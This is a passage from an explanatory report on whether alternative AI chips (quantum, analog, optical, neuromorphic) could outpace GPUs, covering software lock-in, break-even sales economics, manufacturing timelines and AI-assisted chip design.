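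Wolf and colleagues favor the quantum computer by assuming an ordinary processor that does only a billion operations a second, about 300,000 times fewer than an A100, and quantum gates that take 10 nanoseconds, 17,000 times faster than Google's estimate for a Toffoli gate. But they also had to assume an older, slower quantum solver, because nobody has published a comparable estimate for the better one that Liu and colleagues had in mind. If the hidden constants were the same, the better solver would be about 400,000 times faster, which would cut the 300 billion years to about 700,000.

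### What quantum hardware can do in late 2026

Quantum hardware has improved quickly. In late 2024, Atom Computing and Microsoft linked 24 logical qubits in one shared quantum state, a record at the time, according to Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record*. Most figures since then come from the companies themselves.

| Machine | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
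| IBM, with the University of Chicago | July 2026 | 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates in one circuit |
| Infleqtion | September 2026 | 30 linked logical qubits made from 80 physical ones |
| Quantinuum's Helios | October 2026 | 5 errors per million rounds of checking, in memory only |
| Google's Willow, for comparison | earlier | 772 errors per million rounds |

The T gate in the first row, like the Toffoli gate, takes a lot of resources to protect from errors. IBM (2026) says its circuit ran in about 15 minutes and that leading ordinary methods would take infeasibly long. The task was to sample from a distribution chosen because it is hard to imitate, so it has no direct use in AI. Similar claims have also failed before. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a quantum calculation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force simulation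 until researchers reproduced it with cleverer ordinary methods. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reports the Infleqtion result, along with quarterly revenue of $12.6 million, so these machines are still a very small business.

Quantinuum (2026) used up to 37 physical qubits for each logical qubit, so its 98-qubit machine has room for only two logical qubits of that quality. Computing with information is also harder than storing it. The error rate for a simple operation between two logical qubits was about seven in 100,000, or one error every 14,000 operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

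Errors fell about twelvefold each time the team enlarged the code, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37. If that continues, six more enlargements would bring the error rate from five in a million to about two in a trillion, with 271 physical qubits for each logical one. Quantinuum uses roughly this reasoning to project that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical qubits with one error per trillion operations. That machine would be 300 times the size of Helios, and nobody knows whether the twelvefold gain will hold at that size. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved, said the result helps remove one of the field's main technical risks. Quantinuum expects its fully error-corrected computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029.

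Better algorithms could help as much as better machines. Researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra used language models to redesign quantum circuits for eight tasks, which cut the combined demand for qubits and running time by a factor of 4 to more than 9,100, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*. Even if the largest of those gains carried over to training, it would cut the 300 billion years only to about 35 million.

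### Chemistry, code-breaking and training data

Progress in quantum hardware matters much more for chemistry and code-breaking than for AI. Both have quantum algorithms with an exponential speed-up, and both need only small inputs. A short list of atoms and positions describes a molecule, and a typical encryption key is only a few hundred bytes long. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), broad practical uses, including chemistry, materials and cryptography, will need between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. One run of the solver in the training estimate, for a model with 1,000 weights, would need about 10^17 T gates, at least 100,000 times as many. A quantum computer powerful enough for chemistry could therefore still be useless for training neural networks.

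If quantum computers succeed in chemistry, they could help AI indirectly by producing training data. Models that predict how molecules behave learn partly from approximate calculations on ordinary computers, which fail for some molecules, including many with metal atoms. A quantum computer could calculate the properties of some of these molecules accurately. This task avoids the problems of loading data and reading out results, because a molecule takes few numbers to describe and the answer may be a single energy.

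However, a quantum computer would produce little data. At the optimistic gate time of 10 microseconds, with operations running one after another, a calculation of a billion operations takes 2.8 hours and one of a trillion takes 116 days. One machine would therefore produce between about 3 and 3,000 results a year. That could be enough to check and correct the faster approximations, which could then generate the millions of examples that a model needs. Developers would get better models for designing drugs, batteries and perhaps materials for chips, but they would still train them on GPUs at the usual price.

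## Would existing software keep a better chip out of use?

Quantum computers would need entirely new algorithms to be useful for AI. Analog, optical and energy-recovering chips perform operations much closer to a GPU's, but developers would still have to rewrite software they have spent almost twenty years tuning for Nvidia's chips. Weak software has hurt several makers of ordinary digital AI chips, but it hasn't stopped Google or Amazon, because the largest developers now spend so much on computation that even a small saving covers the cost of a rewrite. A much cheaper chip would therefore probably find buyers, but software could delay its adoption by several years, especially if the chip's results differed from a GPU's.

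### How neural networks got their hardware

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time.

Researchers had most of the ideas needed for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, dates from the 1960s, and researchers reinvented it in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network that read handwritten digits. Hooker describes the years that followed as lost decades, in which most AI researchers worked on other methods. The general-purpose processors of the time (CPUs) ran varied instructions one after another, but neural networks need the same simple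 step thousands of times at once.

Chipmakers developed GPUs to draw video games, a task that repeats one small calculation for every pixel. In the 2000s a few researchers ran neural networks on them, at first by writing the arithmetic as drawing commands. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs in a version of the C programming language.

The payoff came five years later, in 2012. That year Google trained a network to recognize cats, among other things, on 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker contrasts this with a 2013 experiment that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, though those figures seem to describe one machine, and the experiment used three. Also in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. They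 had trained its 60 million weights in under a week on two gaming GPUs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and neural networks soon came to dominate the field.

Unsuitable hardware only partly explains the 23-year wait between LeCun's network and AlexNet. Large sets of labeled photographs did not exist until about 2009, and CPUs had also been too slow. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) gives growth rates for CPU performance of 52% a year until about 2005 and 22% a year after that. At those rates, CPUs became roughly 3,000 times faster during the wait.

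How much GPUs added to this is disputed. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that a GPU ran AlexNet over 35 times as fast as a CPU, equal to 18 years of progress at 22% a year. Engineers at Intel, which makes CPUs, reported in 2010 that GPUs were only about 2.5 times as fast on average across 14 kinds of calculation once the CPU code was equally well tuned, equal to less than five years of progress at that rate. Neural networks suit GPUs better than most of those calculations do, so for this one use the switch may well have been worth more than ten years of progress, at least in speed. If so, the jump came from a chip that was already mass-produced for gamers, and only after programmers had tools for using it.

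### The layers between a model and a chip

AI developers rarely write instructions for a chip directly. They describe a model in a framework, usually PyTorch, with commands such as "multiply these two grids." PyTorch runs a kernel, a small program that does one operation on one kind of chip. A good kernel cuts the grids into tiles that fit the chip's fastest memory and fetches each tile just before the chip needs it. Compilers combine several steps into one, and libraries divide the work among thousands of chips. IBM's 7090 could run programs written for the 709. But a kernel written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, cannot run on another maker's chip until someone translates or rewrites it.

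Software tuning can matter as much as several years of hardware progress. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Buffalo published FlashAttention, a kernel that reorders a language model's attention computation to move far less data to and from main memory. It trained GPT-2 about three times as fast as earlier methods without changing the result. A threefold gain equals about four years of hardware progress at 30% a year, so a new chip that was three times better on paper could lose its whole advantage without such a kernel.

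PyTorch has about 2,000 operations, counting variants, and a new chip needs a working version of each one that its customers use. PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, introduced a set of about 250 basic operations from which software can build the rest. This makes it easier to get a model running on a new chip, but the code for the operations that take up most of the running time still needs tuning by hand.

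The last layer is the model itself. Researchers keep the designs that run well on the machines they have, and the engineers' blog Computer Architecture Today notes that current chips are exceptionally good at large matrix multiplications, which makes any other approach unlikely to succeed. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were meant to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs), because they depart from the usual sequence of matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion models, which would benefit from nearly free arithmetic.

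This selection helps some of the new technologies. Analog and optical chips are built for matrix multiplication, so decades of research have produced models that partly suit them, although attention does not suit analog memory. Neuromorphic chips are worse off because they need models in which most neurons stay inactive. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for such hardware before it is widely available, which would also give chipmakers a market. Some teams already do this by training spiking language models on GPUs, but these models have not yet beaten ordinary ones.

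### How many chips must a newcomer sell?

Designing a chip costs about the same whether its maker sells a thousand or a million. Thompson and Spanuth worked out how many a specialized chip must sell to be a better buy than a general-purpose one. Their formula compares one specialized chip with the series of ever-better ordinary chips that a user could buy for the same money:

break-even speed-up = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

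T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

Here r is ln(1 + λ), where λ is the yearly improvement of ordinary chips. T is the number of years the series of ordinary chips would last, and m is the number of years a user keeps each one. F is the fixed cost of the specialized chip, κ is the cost of making one more, and N is the number sold. Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and κ at $50. They assume that an ordinary chip costs $100, half of which covers its share of fixed costs.

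Suppose a company sells 167,000 specialized chips. Each costs $230, including $180 of fixed cost. The same money would buy 2.3 ordinary chips, which would last 9.2 years if used one after another. If ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, their average performance over the 9.2 years is ten times that of the first one. A specialized chip therefore has to be ten times as fast as the first ordinary chip to break even.

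| Speed-up of the specialized chip | Break-even sales, rival improving 48% a year | Rival improving 30% a year | Rival improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 430,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 100,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 53,000 | 15,000 |

The first and last sales columns are Thompson and Spanuth's results. The 30% column applies their formula to the rate at which AI chips now improve. In 2018 they counted GPUs among the specialized challengers, but GPUs are now the standard chips that others have to beat.

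The formula assumes that the user buys ordinary chips one after another, which fits a user with one computer better than an AI developer. An AI developer can buy ten at once and split the work among them. A chip that is ten times faster is then worth ten times the price, or $1,000, and the break-even point falls to about 32,000 chips.

Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for roughly $32,000. If a newcomer spent $500 million on design and software, about as much as Unconventional AI raised in its first round, and made an equally good chip at the same cost, it would recover the investment after about 20,000 sales at Nvidia's price. At half that price, it would need about 52,000. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* reports a single purchase of about one million TPUs for the AI developer Anthropic. One large customer would therefore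 be enough, but a newcomer that failed to win one might struggle to sell 20,000 chips to smaller customers.

### Do early leads last?

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published the standard model of how a market gets locked in to one technology. Earlier users make a technology more valuable to later ones by producing software, training workers and finding faults. Suppose half of all users get a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, the other half get the reverse, and every earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Users arrive in random order. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even those who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing. Chance in the order of early arrivals therefore decides the winner, which need not be the technology that would have been better in the long run.

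The best-known example is Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most offices used, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew. David cited US Navy experiments which found that the speed gained by switching to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized this example in 1990. They pointed out flaws in the Navy study and evidence that August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout, was involved in it. A government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. They also argued that a market rarely stays with a much worse technology, because anyone who could profit from a switch has a reason to pay for it. By this argument, lock-in protects an established technology from slightly better rivals but not from far better ones.

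Each side describes part of the AI chip market. A university laboratory or small company relies on kernels that others have written, so it benefits from every other CUDA user, as in Arthur's model. The largest developers write many of their own kernels and gain less from what others use. They would also keep most of the savings from switching, which makes them the kind of party Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind.

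The more a developer spends on computation, the more it can save by switching to a better chip. If a developer spends S a year on computation, a new chip does R times as much per dollar, and moving the software costs M, the move pays for itself within a year when the annual savings, S × (1 − 1/R), are greater than M. The table assumes that M is $100 million, enough to pay 200 engineers $500,000 each.

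| Yearly spending on computation | Gain per dollar needed to repay the move in a year |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Impossible, even with free chips |
| $200 million | 2 times |
| $1 billion | 1.11 times |
| $18 billion | 1.006 times |

The last row uses Anthropic's current rate of spending on computing, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Even if moving cost ten times as much, a 6% gain would repay it within a year.

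Early leads in AI software have also disappeared. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reminded analysts that people had expected Google's TensorFlow to be the dominant AI framework, but PyTorch is now much bigger. But both frameworks ran on Nvidia's GPUs, so the change did not make AI software less dependent on those chips. Jassy also has a reason to argue that no early leader stays alone at the top, because Amazon sells access to many companies' models.

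### The largest buyers already use other chips

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It wrote its own software to coordinate work across the four kinds of chip, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune. Tom's Hardware adds up the supply deals in Anthropic's IPO filing to between $780 billion and $810 billion, with about half for TPUs and about a third for Nvidia's chips. That total mixes minimum payments with upper limits and estimates, and Anthropic can cancel the largest Nvidia deal at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

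Other developers are moving the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports Google's first sales of TPUs to outside customers. OpenAI has rented TPUs since 2025 and planned to deploy its own chip, designed with Broadcom, before the end of 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) reports, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI now intends to buy TPUs as well, though the terms were not final. Oracle will also offer TPUs in its cloud.

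Amazon said in July 2026 that its chip business exceeded $25 billion a year, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). The figure probably includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor. On its earnings call, Amazon claimed that its customers saved over $2 billion in the third quarter by using Trainium and Graviton, and said it plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027 (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026).

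Buyers did not need a tenfold improvement to switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 at a gross margin of 30%. Nvidia's margin on the B200 is about 80%, so Google's lower margin may explain much of the TPUs' appeal.

A start-up would find it harder to repeat this success, even with a better chip. Google had run its own products on TPUs for about a decade before it sold them in volume, so buyers knew that the chips and software worked at scale. Anthropic also says that demand for its services exceeds its computing capacity, and a company that cannot get enough GPUs is more willing to rewrite its software. Broadcom agreed to cover about $30 billion of the million-TPU purchase if Anthropic stopped paying, a guarantee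 that a company with one prototype could not offer.

### Working chips without customers

Several start-ups built working chips but sold very few. Graphcore, a British company that investors valued at $2.8 billion in 2020, had revenue of only $2.7 million in 2022, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024. Large companies have struggled too. Intel bought the chip start-up Habana Labs for about $2 billion in 2019 and hoped to sell over $500 million of its Gaudi AI chips in 2024. It missed that target, and Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive at the time, partly blamed software that was hard to use.

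The start-ups had other problems besides software. Graphcore's processors relied on a small amount of fast memory on the chip, which suited the image models of the late 2010s better than the large language models that followed. The start-ups also had to sell to companies that could instead wait a year for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Chips that do something GPUs do badly have recently had more commercial success. In the first half of 2024, one customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi, accounted for 87% of Cerebras's revenue. But in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips generate answers for individual users very quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license the technology of Groq, which also specialized in fast answers, for a reported $20 billion. Analog memory has its largest advantage in the same market, where each chip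 serves few users at a time.

### AI systems that write the missing software

Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting code at $11 a line, so a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million to rewrite, and one the size of Microsoft Office, with 45 million lines, about $500 million. If rival chips improve 48% a year, adding $500 million to the fixed cost in their formula raises the break-even for a tenfold speed-up from 167,000 chips to 2.9 million. If AI systems cut the cost of rewriting to a tenth, the break-even would fall to about 440,000 chips.

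Early tests of AI on this kind of work gave mixed results. KernelBench, a Stanford paper from early 2025, asked language models to write GPU kernels for 250 AI tasks. The best models matched PyTorch's speed less than 20% of the time on the first attempt. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported better results from AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It sped up an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models by 23% and a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what they can do now.

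Kernels suit this method because a computer can check them automatically by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, confirming that the outputs agree and measuring which is faster. But AI systems will help established chips too, since a model that can tune code for a new chip can also find faster code for an Nvidia GPU. AI tuning narrows the gap between new and established chips mainly because mature chips have less left to gain.

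Thompson and Spanuth note that the cost of rewriting software also makes developers who have moved to a new chip slower to leave it. If translating software became cheap, a start-up could win customers more easily but would also lose them more easily to the next Nvidia generation.

### When the chip gives different answers

TPUs and Trainium are digital, so developers can check that a program still works by comparing its results with a GPU's. The last digits may differ because rounding depends on the order of additions, but engineers know how to allow for that. Analog and optical chips are noisy, so the same calculation gives a slightly different result each time. Weights stored in phase-change memory also drift, so a chip that passes a test may fail it a week later.

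Developers would then have to test the whole model statistically. Suppose a model answers 72% of questions correctly, about what the language model Phi-4 scored in the simulation of resistive memory. To distinguish a loss of one percentage point from chance, a tester would need about 16,000 questions on each chip, or fewer if both chips ran the same questions. Comparing the outputs of digital chips takes only a few calculations. Noise also hides programming errors, because a wrong result may look like a noisy one.

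The model may also need changes, such as training with added noise, which IBM used for its Hermes chip. Developers would have to repeat this work for each new model, and they now replace their models every few months. The work would be easiest to justify for a model that stays in use for years, such as one that runs in a car.

A chipmaker can avoid much of this work by making the analog arithmetic more precise, as Lightmatter did, but that requires more precise converters, which use more energy.

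The optical start-up Arago also promises compatibility. Its chief executive, Nicolas Muller, says in Evertiq's *Arago raises $26M to slash AI energy consumption with new photonic chip* that the company doesn't "have the luxury of waiting for the ecosystem to adapt". Arago aims to use a tenth of the energy of leading GPUs at the same performance and cost. If it meets those targets, buyers would save only on electricity, which would improve price-performance by a factor of about 1.1.

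| Kind of chip | Results compared with a GPU's | What developers must change |
|---|---|---|
| TPU, Trainium | Same apart from rounding | Compilers and kernels |
| Energy-recovering | Same apart from rounding | Compilers and kernels |
| Analog memory, optical | Noisy | Also testing, calibration and often the model's weights |
| Neuromorphic | Depends on the model | Also the model's design and training |
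| Quantum | Not comparable | The whole algorithm |

Katti and colleagues think the main obstacles for digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 are software, training and a lack of suitable tasks, whereas the analog chip Hermes is held back mainly by its memory cells. Better tools would therefore help neuromorphic chips sooner than analog chips, which first need better devices.

Time spent rewriting software after a chip goes on sale also raises the bar for a jump, just as a later launch would, because GPUs keep improving. If they improve by 30% a year, two years of rewriting would raise the bar from 14 times today's computation per dollar to 23 times. Five years, the time from CUDA's release to AlexNet, would raise it to 51 times.

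## How fast could a working prototype reach mass production, and could AI shorten the wait?

New kinds of transistor and chipmaking machinery have typically reached mass production 12 or 13 years after a convincing prototype and two or three decades after the first demonstration. A device that existing factories can make might need only a few years. AI has begun to speed up the design of ordinary digital chips, but much of the wait for a new device goes into experiments on real wafers, reliability tests and factory construction, which AI can speed up much less.

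### From one good device to millions of good chips

After a laboratory has made one working device, a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, still needs a recipe of hundreds of steps that produces the same device billions of times. Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* says that research, equipment, integration and pilot production happen in different places, and that years are lost in the handoffs between them. Factories are also reluctant to add a new material to a working line. In Semiconductor Engineering's *From Lab to Fab*, John Sturtevant of the design-software company Siemens EDA says "the rule is don't touch anything" once a line has an established yield.

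Outside designers then need a process design kit. *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026) describes this as the device models, layout rules, automatic checks and reliability limits that let a company design a chip without controlling the factory. The foundry can't finish the kit while the process is still changing, but it needs test chips to learn what to change. A kit for an analog chip would also have to describe how much the cells vary and drift.

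Yield is the share of chips that work. The simplest estimate is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. For a chip of 8 square centimeters, about the size of an H100, 0.1 defects per square centimeter gives a yield of 45%, and 0.5 gives 1.8%. At the higher defect rate, each good chip takes about 25 times as much silicon, which would cancel a twentyfold advantage if silicon were most of the cost. A chip of one square centimeter still yields 61% at that rate, which is one reason new processes often start with small chips such as those in phones. Engineers lower D by making wafers, inspecting them and adjusting the recipe. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a leading-edge factory, so engineers can complete only about four rounds a year, although they overlap several batches.

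Packaging connects a chip to its memory, power and cooling. For an optical chip, it also connects the lasers and fibers. Packaging can be a bottleneck even for standard silicon. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, couldn't meet demand for the packaging that AI chips need.

Customers also want evidence that a chip will last for years. Manufacturers speed up aging by running chips hot, and estimate the acceleration as:

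acceleration = e^[(Ea / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the energy barrier of the process that causes the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon, 1,000 hours of testing at 125°C represent about nine years of use at 55°C. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, the same test represents about nine months. For a new material, nobody knows the barrier in advance, so engineers have to test at several temperatures and wait for failures.

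Manufacturers then have to build the production capacity. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan.

### How long earlier technologies took

In a flat transistor, a gate on top of a channel turns the current on and off. As channels got shorter, the gate could no longer stop the current completely, and chips wasted power. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin upright fin so the gate can control it from three sides.

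Hitachi researchers demonstrated the idea behind the FinFET transistor in 1989, according to the engineering society IEEE. Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley started its own work in 1997, according to *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011), and published a version that was easier to manufacture in 1999. Hu told companies then that production was about ten years away. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), he said he was "off by one". Intel disclosed its version in 2002, according to its *New Transistors for 22 Nanometer Chips Have an Unprecedented Combination* (2011), and sold the first products in 2012.

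Some of that time went into learning to make the fins. They were 8 nanometers wide, too narrow for the lithography of the time to print directly, so engineers invented a way to form them along the sidewalls of wider shapes, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started*. The two production obstacles Hu named were keeping the fins uniform and adapting circuit designs to the new transistor. Intel had an advantage in adapting designs because it employed both the designers and the process engineers. The industry also had little reason to hurry, because flat transistors kept working until features shrank to around 25 nanometers.

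Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took longer. It prints circuit patterns with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which air and glass absorb, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT showed the first images in 1986 to an audience that doubted them. Intel committed $200 million to EUV in 1992, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

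*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) covers the rest of the history from inside ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all EUV machines. ASML began its program in 1997, shipped prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production machine in 2013. The first phone with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 13 years later than Jos Benschop, who started the program, had once predicted.

The basic parts of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine worked by 2010, but it printed too few wafers to be affordable. To print 125 wafers an hour, ASML needed a 250-watt light source, which it achieved by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Chipmakers then took one or two product generations to adapt their masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software.

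| Technology | Starting point | First volume products | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in large computers | First transistor, 1947 | 1959 | 12 |
| FinFET | Hitachi's device, 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| FinFET | Berkeley's paper, 1999 | 2012 | 13 |
| EUV | First images, 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| EUV | ASML's prototypes, 2006 | 2019 | 13 |

The 13-year figures fit the 10 to 15 years that Futurum Group's *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner to Drive Semiconductor R&D Roadmap* gives as usual for new chip materials. If ordinary chips improve 30% a year, a device 12 years from the market would need about 320 times today's computation per dollar to count as a jump. These cases may overstate the wait, because AI developers are short of computation now, while chipmakers could postpone FinFETs until they needed them. They may also understate it, because they include only technologies that reached mass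 production.

Even a technology in production can stall. In 2022, Samsung started making the FinFET's successor, a transistor whose gate completely surrounds the channel. Because of yield problems, SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* forecast high-volume chips only in 2024.

Several alternatives to GPUs can skip part of this path. Digital neuromorphic and energy-recovering chips use ordinary CMOS processes, and some foundries already offer flash or resistive memory in older processes. Even Neurophos, which plans to use ordinary factories, expects at least three years between its first test chip and mass production.

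### How a slow ramp hides a sudden gain

Suppose a new device does 20 times as much computation per dollar as the ordinary chips on sale each year, and supplies 1% of new computation in its first year, 5% in its second and 20% in its third. If its share is x, average price-performance rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − x + x/20)

In the third year this is 1 / (0.8 + 0.01), or 1.23. The table assumes that ordinary chips improve 30% a year.

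| Year | New device's share of computation | Gain in the average | Yearly growth of the average | Average ahead of trend | Best product ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 times | 31% | 0.04 years | 11.4 years |
| 2 | 5% | 1.05 times | 35% | 0.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 | 20% | 1.23 times | 53% | 0.8 years | 11.4 years |

The best computation per dollar on sale jumps on the first day. Growth in the average picks up to 53% in the third year, well below the 91% that Epoch AI recorded for chips bought in 2025. The average wouldn't be ten years ahead of trend until the device supplied about 98% of new computation. That would take about two-thirds of spending, because each dollar spent on the device buys so much more computation. "20% of new computing" therefore has to mean 20% of the computation. If the device received 20% of the spending, the average would rise 4.8-fold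 and be six years ahead.

The example also assumes that the new device keeps improving as fast as its rivals. If it didn't improve at all, its 11.4-year lead would shrink by a year every year, and after 17 months it would be too small for a jump.

Such a ramp would require the device's output to grow 13-fold in the second year and tenfold in the third. This assumes that total new computation grows about 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's raw AI computing capacity. By comparison, ASML planned in 2022 to go from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, and even that strained its suppliers. VerWey counts 5,000 suppliers, which provide 100,000 parts for each machine.

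One developer might buy the whole supply, so neither the average product nor the best one is quite the right measure for AI progress. If a company that normally buys 10% of ordinary chips also got all of the new devices in the third year, it would have 3.5 times as much computation for 13% more money, which puts its computation per dollar 4.3 years ahead of trend. But while the device is scarce, its maker has little reason to sell it at a twentieth of the usual price per operation. It could charge almost as much per operation as Nvidia and keep the difference. Buyers' price-performance would then barely improve, even for the best product.

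The two measures already differ for GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release price and power draw rose almost twice as fast for each year's top Nvidia chips as for the average across its datacenter range.

### What AI has already sped up

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the most prominent example of AI use in chip design. OpenAI said in June 2026 that its own models had sped up the work, which took nine months from design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. The usual time is two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to AI. Washenko (2026), in *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom*, reports that OpenAI also credited Broadcom's expertise and the close cooperation between the two companies, and that the models did only parts of the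 work. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) cites Jalapeño as an encouraging case of AI agents in chip design, but says nobody has published how the team worked.

*OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that samples of the chip were running in the laboratory when OpenAI announced it, with first deployment planned for the end of 2026. So even for standard silicon, the steps after the first samples take at least half a year. Broadcom's chief executive says that early samples cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical GPU. If so, that equals 2.6 years of progress at 30% a year.

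Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that AI agents built by the start-up Verkor designed an accelerator in 80 hours from a research paper and a short request. The circuit compresses a language model's KV cache 4.3-fold and computes attention on the compressed data. Five months earlier, the previous version of the system had needed a precise specification to design a simple processor. Verkor mapped the new design onto a reprogrammable chip running at 125 megahertz but hasn't manufactured it. The company also lacked the servers to simulate the whole model with more than 64 tokens of context. Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck.

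By one estimate, a conventional chip project costs over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, which suggests how much money and time AI could save. If a newcomer charged Nvidia's price, cutting its fixed costs from $500 million to $50 million would lower its break-even sales from about 20,000 chips to about 2,000. Fixed costs couldn't fall much below $50 million for the most advanced chips, because the masks for a 2-nanometer chip alone cost over $30 million. Cheaper design would let more start-ups try unusual devices.

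As with kernels, AI does well here because software can check its proposals. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) describes agents that suggest designs and conventional programs that verify their timing and power. Those programs are only as accurate as the device models in the foundry's kit, and for a new device those models hardly exist until someone has made and measured many copies of it.

Optical chips are further along than most, because Maxwell's equations predict very well how light behaves in a known shape. In inverse design, an engineer specifies what a component should do to light, and a program searches for a shape that does it. Zhu and colleagues review AI tools for inverse design, faster simulation and automatic layout. They consider these tools pivotal for turning laboratory prototypes into reproducible systems, but also list gaps in them. Factories don't print shapes exactly as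 drawn, so a design that works in simulation still needs test wafers.

### The case for a much faster handover

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill make the broadest argument in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production, and each improvement provides more AI labor for the next round. They expect the software loop to be fastest, the chip-technology loop to take months per round and the production loop to take years. They argue that any one loop could make progress accelerate, and that all three together could raise effective computation by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits.

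That total includes better software and far more chips, so it isn't a forecast of price-performance. The estimate of how much chips could improve is also in operations per joule, which has little effect on cost at today's electricity prices. Any round of improvement that needs a new lithography machine or a new factory would take longer than months.

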